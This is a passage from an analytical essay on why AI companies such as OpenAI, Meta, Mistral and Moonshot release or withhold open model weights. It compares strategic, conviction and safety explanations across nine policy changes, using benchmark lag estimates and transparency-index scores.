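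Lambert's best argument was that organisations could fine-tune an open model to defend their own systems. He didn't think the world should rely on one private company to decide how secure its essential software is. He added that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them, because another country would build them. He wanted researchers to measure how quickly open models were catching up at hacking. If the danger proved real, he wanted governments to consider rules for that skill instead of a general ban.

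Much of this depended on how quickly open models would catch up. Lambert called a delay of six to 18 months "a total blessing", because it gave people time to see what the best closed models could do. By autumn Hugging Face estimated the general gap at two to five months. That left defenders less time than Lambert had expected, though it doesn't mean an open model had matched Mythos at hacking.

If worry about hacking had determined what companies released, they would have become more cautious about open weights after April. OpenAI's silence fits that prediction. But Moonshot released two stronger models, taking some precautions with the second, and Meta withheld Muse Spark but then published a more capable successor.

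## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Between 2020 and 2026, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Baidu and Alibaba changed their approach to open weights or failed to keep a promise a total of nine times. To compare these cases, we need to know how each company stood against its rivals, especially how much better its model was than the ones people could already download.

### How far open models trail closed ones

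Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a closed model with at least the same score was first publicly available to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model's lag keeps growing after its release, and by 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, by then the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

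The research group Epoch AI, using its own index that combines many tests, put the average lag of open models at three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Open models are further behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found a lag of four to seven months.

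How far behind open models appear to be depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models were catching up about twice as fast with each new era of AI. But for their own work they still preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 had scored higher on their tests.

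Rankings also change within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index when it launched on 23 October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. A company's ranking is therefore only a rough guide to its motives, particularly since its executives also know about models they haven't released.

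### The nine cases

The last column of the table is a judgment about which explanation fits best, and readers may reasonably disagree with some of the entries.

| Change | Standing against rivals | Income from model access | Released, compared with its own best | Reason given | Condition stated beforehand | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3, 2020 | Ahead | First sales that June | Nothing | Funding, size, misuse | Secrecy for safety, not for private benefit | Strategic, partly safety |
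| Mistral withholds Large, February 2024 | Behind GPT-4, ahead of most open models | Just starting | Smaller models, already out | A commercial range beside the open one | Some models would be commercial | Strategic |
| Alibaba withholds Max models, from January 2025 | Close to the best open models | Part of its cloud business | Smaller models | Little said publicly | None known | Strategic |
| Baidu opens Ernie 4.5, June 2025 | Losing ground in China | Small beside search | Slightly older models | More users | None known | Strategic |
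| OpenAI opens gpt-oss, August 2025 | Ahead overall, behind the best open models | Large | Much weaker models | Customer demand, American leadership | Must stay below "High" risk | Strategic, and safety agrees |
| Mistral opens Large 3, December 2025 | Behind the leaders, with strong free rivals | Growing, alongside services | Its largest model | Wide access to AI | Some models would be open | Strategic or conviction |
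| xAI misses its date for Grok 3, February 2026 | Selling newer models | Probably little from Grok 3 | Nothing newer than Grok 2 | Little said publicly | Open once the successor is stable | None |
| Meta withholds Muse Spark, April 2026 | Between the open and closed leaders | None yet, but planned | Nothing | Later versions might be open | Open "as long as it's helping us" | Strategic in hindsight, partly safety |
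| Meta opens Muse Spark 1.2, October 2026 | Behind the best Chinese open models | Three months of sales | At least three newer models stayed closed | Keeping power balanced | Must meet Meta's risk thresholds | Strategic |

### How the predictions did

The strategic explanation was most accurate in predicting that companies would give away their smaller or older models. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a larger gap than the 2026 average between the best open and closed models. Artificial Analysis also ranked gpt-oss-120b behind two other open models, the updated R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta did much the same a year later. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Muse Spark 1.3 at 61, four points above version 1.2, whose weights Meta hadn't yet released.

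Alibaba fits the pattern less well. It kept Qwen3-Max closed, but Epoch AI scored that model at 144.9 and Alibaba's open Qwen3 at 145.8. Only the open model was a reasoning model, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Alibaba doesn't seem to have been protecting a model that was clearly better than its open one. Its wish to be the only cloud company hosting a very large model may explain the decision better.

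Companies also tended to reopen after a rival had released a strong open model, as the strategic explanation predicts. Baidu promised to open Ernie 4.5 25 days after DeepSeek released R1, and Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 25 days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because an open model that causes a stir comes out every four to six months, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). If one comes out every 150 days, an announcement on a random date has a one-in-six chance of falling within 25 days of the latest release. Meta had also planned since April to release open versions. The evidence is stronger for Baidu and OpenAI, because Robin Li and Altman both named DeepSeek as an influence.

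Lambert has found that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more readily than Chinese models of similar size and quality. Meta and OpenAI could therefore win users even with models that weren't the best available. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open, for example, below two free Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

The strategic explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta closed Muse Spark while it was behind. Epoch AI scored the model at 155.1, between GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7 and the open GLM-5.1 at 149.9, though the margins of error overlap. Twelve days after Meta launched Muse Spark, Moonshot released an open model that scored 151.6. Meta's advantage over free models was shrinking before it had sold any access, so waiting was unlikely to pay off unless Meta expected its next models to be much better.

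Moonshot's own behaviour fits the strategic explanation just as poorly. The company depends on selling access, and Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed almost every closed model on one major index, so under the release rule it had a strong reason to keep the model closed. It published the weights anyway, perhaps hoping to make up the lost revenue through fame or licence fees. DeepSeek's openness since R1 is similarly hard to explain as strategy.

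Safety concerns are a better explanation for OpenAI's caution since gpt-oss than for Meta's decision to publish a large model in October 2026. That month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

None of the explanations does well with Grok 3, which xAI could have released at little cost and didn't call dangerous.

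### Why a release while behind proves little

In a made-up example, 50 of 100 AI companies release weights out of conviction, and the other 50 do whatever helps them against competitors. When a company is behind and a comparable model is already free, 45 of the conviction companies release their models. So do 40 of the strategic ones, because they have little to lose. The chance that a company that releases its model acted out of conviction is then 45 out of 85, or 53 percent, barely higher than the 50 percent we would have estimated before the release.

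Now suppose that releasing the weights would lose a company a lot of money. Forty of the conviction companies still release them, but only five of the strategic ones do, perhaps by mistake or for some gain that outsiders can't see. The chance that a company that releases its weights is acting from conviction rises to 40 out of 45.

| What the company does | Conviction companies that do it | Strategic companies that do it | Chance of conviction |
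|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a model while behind | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 53% |
| Releases a model at a moderate cost | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 62% |
| Releases a model at a large cost | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 89% |

A strategic company that releases one model because it has nothing to lose will release the next one for the same reason. Meta's first three Llama releases are therefore hardly better evidence of its motives than one would have been.

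DeepSeek could belong in any of the three rows, depending on how much its openness costs. Liang told investors that openness cost nothing at DeepSeek's prices. If he is right, the company's record is weak evidence that it stays open out of conviction, but the evidence is strong if he was understating the cost.

The conclusion also depends on the starting guess. Someone who thinks that only 20 of the 100 companies act out of conviction should put the chance that a particular company does at 67 percent after it makes a costly release, but at only 22 percent after a cheap one.

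### Ai2 and Anthropic, which didn't reverse

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the weights of its Olmo language models along with the training data and code, which is far more than Meta or DeepSeek releases. Nathan Lambert was working on Olmo when he wrote about the gap between open and closed models in February 2026, so he is not a neutral judge of open weights. He wrote that only the most successful open models get any adoption, and that as a model builder he felt this "super close to home".

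Ai2 kept publishing under those conditions and had no large business for the models to support, so conviction is the natural explanation. But it has never had a leading model that it could have sold for billions of dollars. OpenAI started as a similar non-profit and became less open when it decided it needed far more capital. Ai2's record shows that a developer can stay fully open for years if it has other funding and doesn't try to match the biggest companies' spending, but not what its managers would do if they had a model like GPT-4.

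Anthropic has been just as consistent in the other direction, selling access to its Claude models without releasing their weights. This policy fits a sincere worry about safety, since the company has long warned about the dangers of powerful AI, but it fits commercial interest equally well. Few companies would lose more by giving away their best model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since it made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025.

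Anthropic's old models are a slightly better test of whether it withholds weights on principle, since hardly anyone would pay for a Claude model from 2023. A company acting only on strategy might release one for goodwill, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have done so. That is consistent with a principle against releasing weights, but xAI's delay with Grok 3 shows that a company without such a principle can also leave an old model unreleased.

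### Open weights and disclosure

A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little about how it built the model or how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their flagship models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before.

IBM and AI21 Labs both published the weights of their flagship models and averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also published theirs but averaged 30. Anthropic published no weights but scored higher than any of those three.

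The companies disclosed different things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each got 75 percent of the available points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design, much of which anyone who downloads a model can work out. Anthropic got 25 percent. For information about the model's risks, Anthropic got 60 percent, DeepSeek and Meta 20 percent, and Alibaba zero. DeepSeek did fairly well on disclosing the computing used in training, where it came third, but got no points for disclosing how people use its model or how it monitors problems after release. This fits Liang's account of DeepSeek as a group of researchers who like sharing their methods, but fits less well with the idea that DeepSeek is open so that the public can hold it to account.

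Meta's score halved between 2024 and 2025, falling by 29 points. Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of their questions, but Google lost only six points and Amazon two, so the new questions probably don't account for the whole fall. Meta's 2025 score was for Llama 4, whose weights were public. By this measure, Meta was already becoming less open nearly a year before it kept Muse Spark closed.

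Mistral lost 37 points, the most of any company. It had also stopped preparing a report for the index, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Baidu declined to take part. The index excludes non-profits, so it did not score Ai2.

### What nine cases can't settle

The strategic explanation fits eight of the nine rows in the table at least partly, but the table is biased in its favour. It contains only companies that changed course or failed to keep a promise, and a company that acts out of conviction is less likely to do either. Conviction would look more common if the table included Ai2 and DeepSeek's releases since R1. Adding every company that has quietly kept its models closed would probably strengthen the case for the strategic explanation.

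The cases aren't independent either. R1 influenced both OpenAI's return to open weights and Baidu's change of policy. Meta, OpenAI and Mistral also have two rows each, and a company's second decision depends on how its first one turned out.

Talking about a company's motive also hides disagreements inside it. People within both OpenAI and Baidu disagreed about open weights. Someone may sincerely argue for open weights for years and win only when a rival's release leaves the company with little to lose by releasing its own. The decision would then reflect that person's conviction, though its timing would depend on competition.

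The three explanations can also be made to fit almost any decision. If Meta closes a model, someone who favours the strategic explanation can say it wanted to sell access, and if it opens the next one, that it wanted more developers to try its paid products. Someone who favours the conviction explanation can call every closed model an exception for safety, and someone who favours the safety explanation can suppose that there were alarming test results that nobody published. Someone predicting each decision in advance from the strategic explanation and public facts alone would probably have been wrong about both Muse Spark and Kimi K3.1 Pro.
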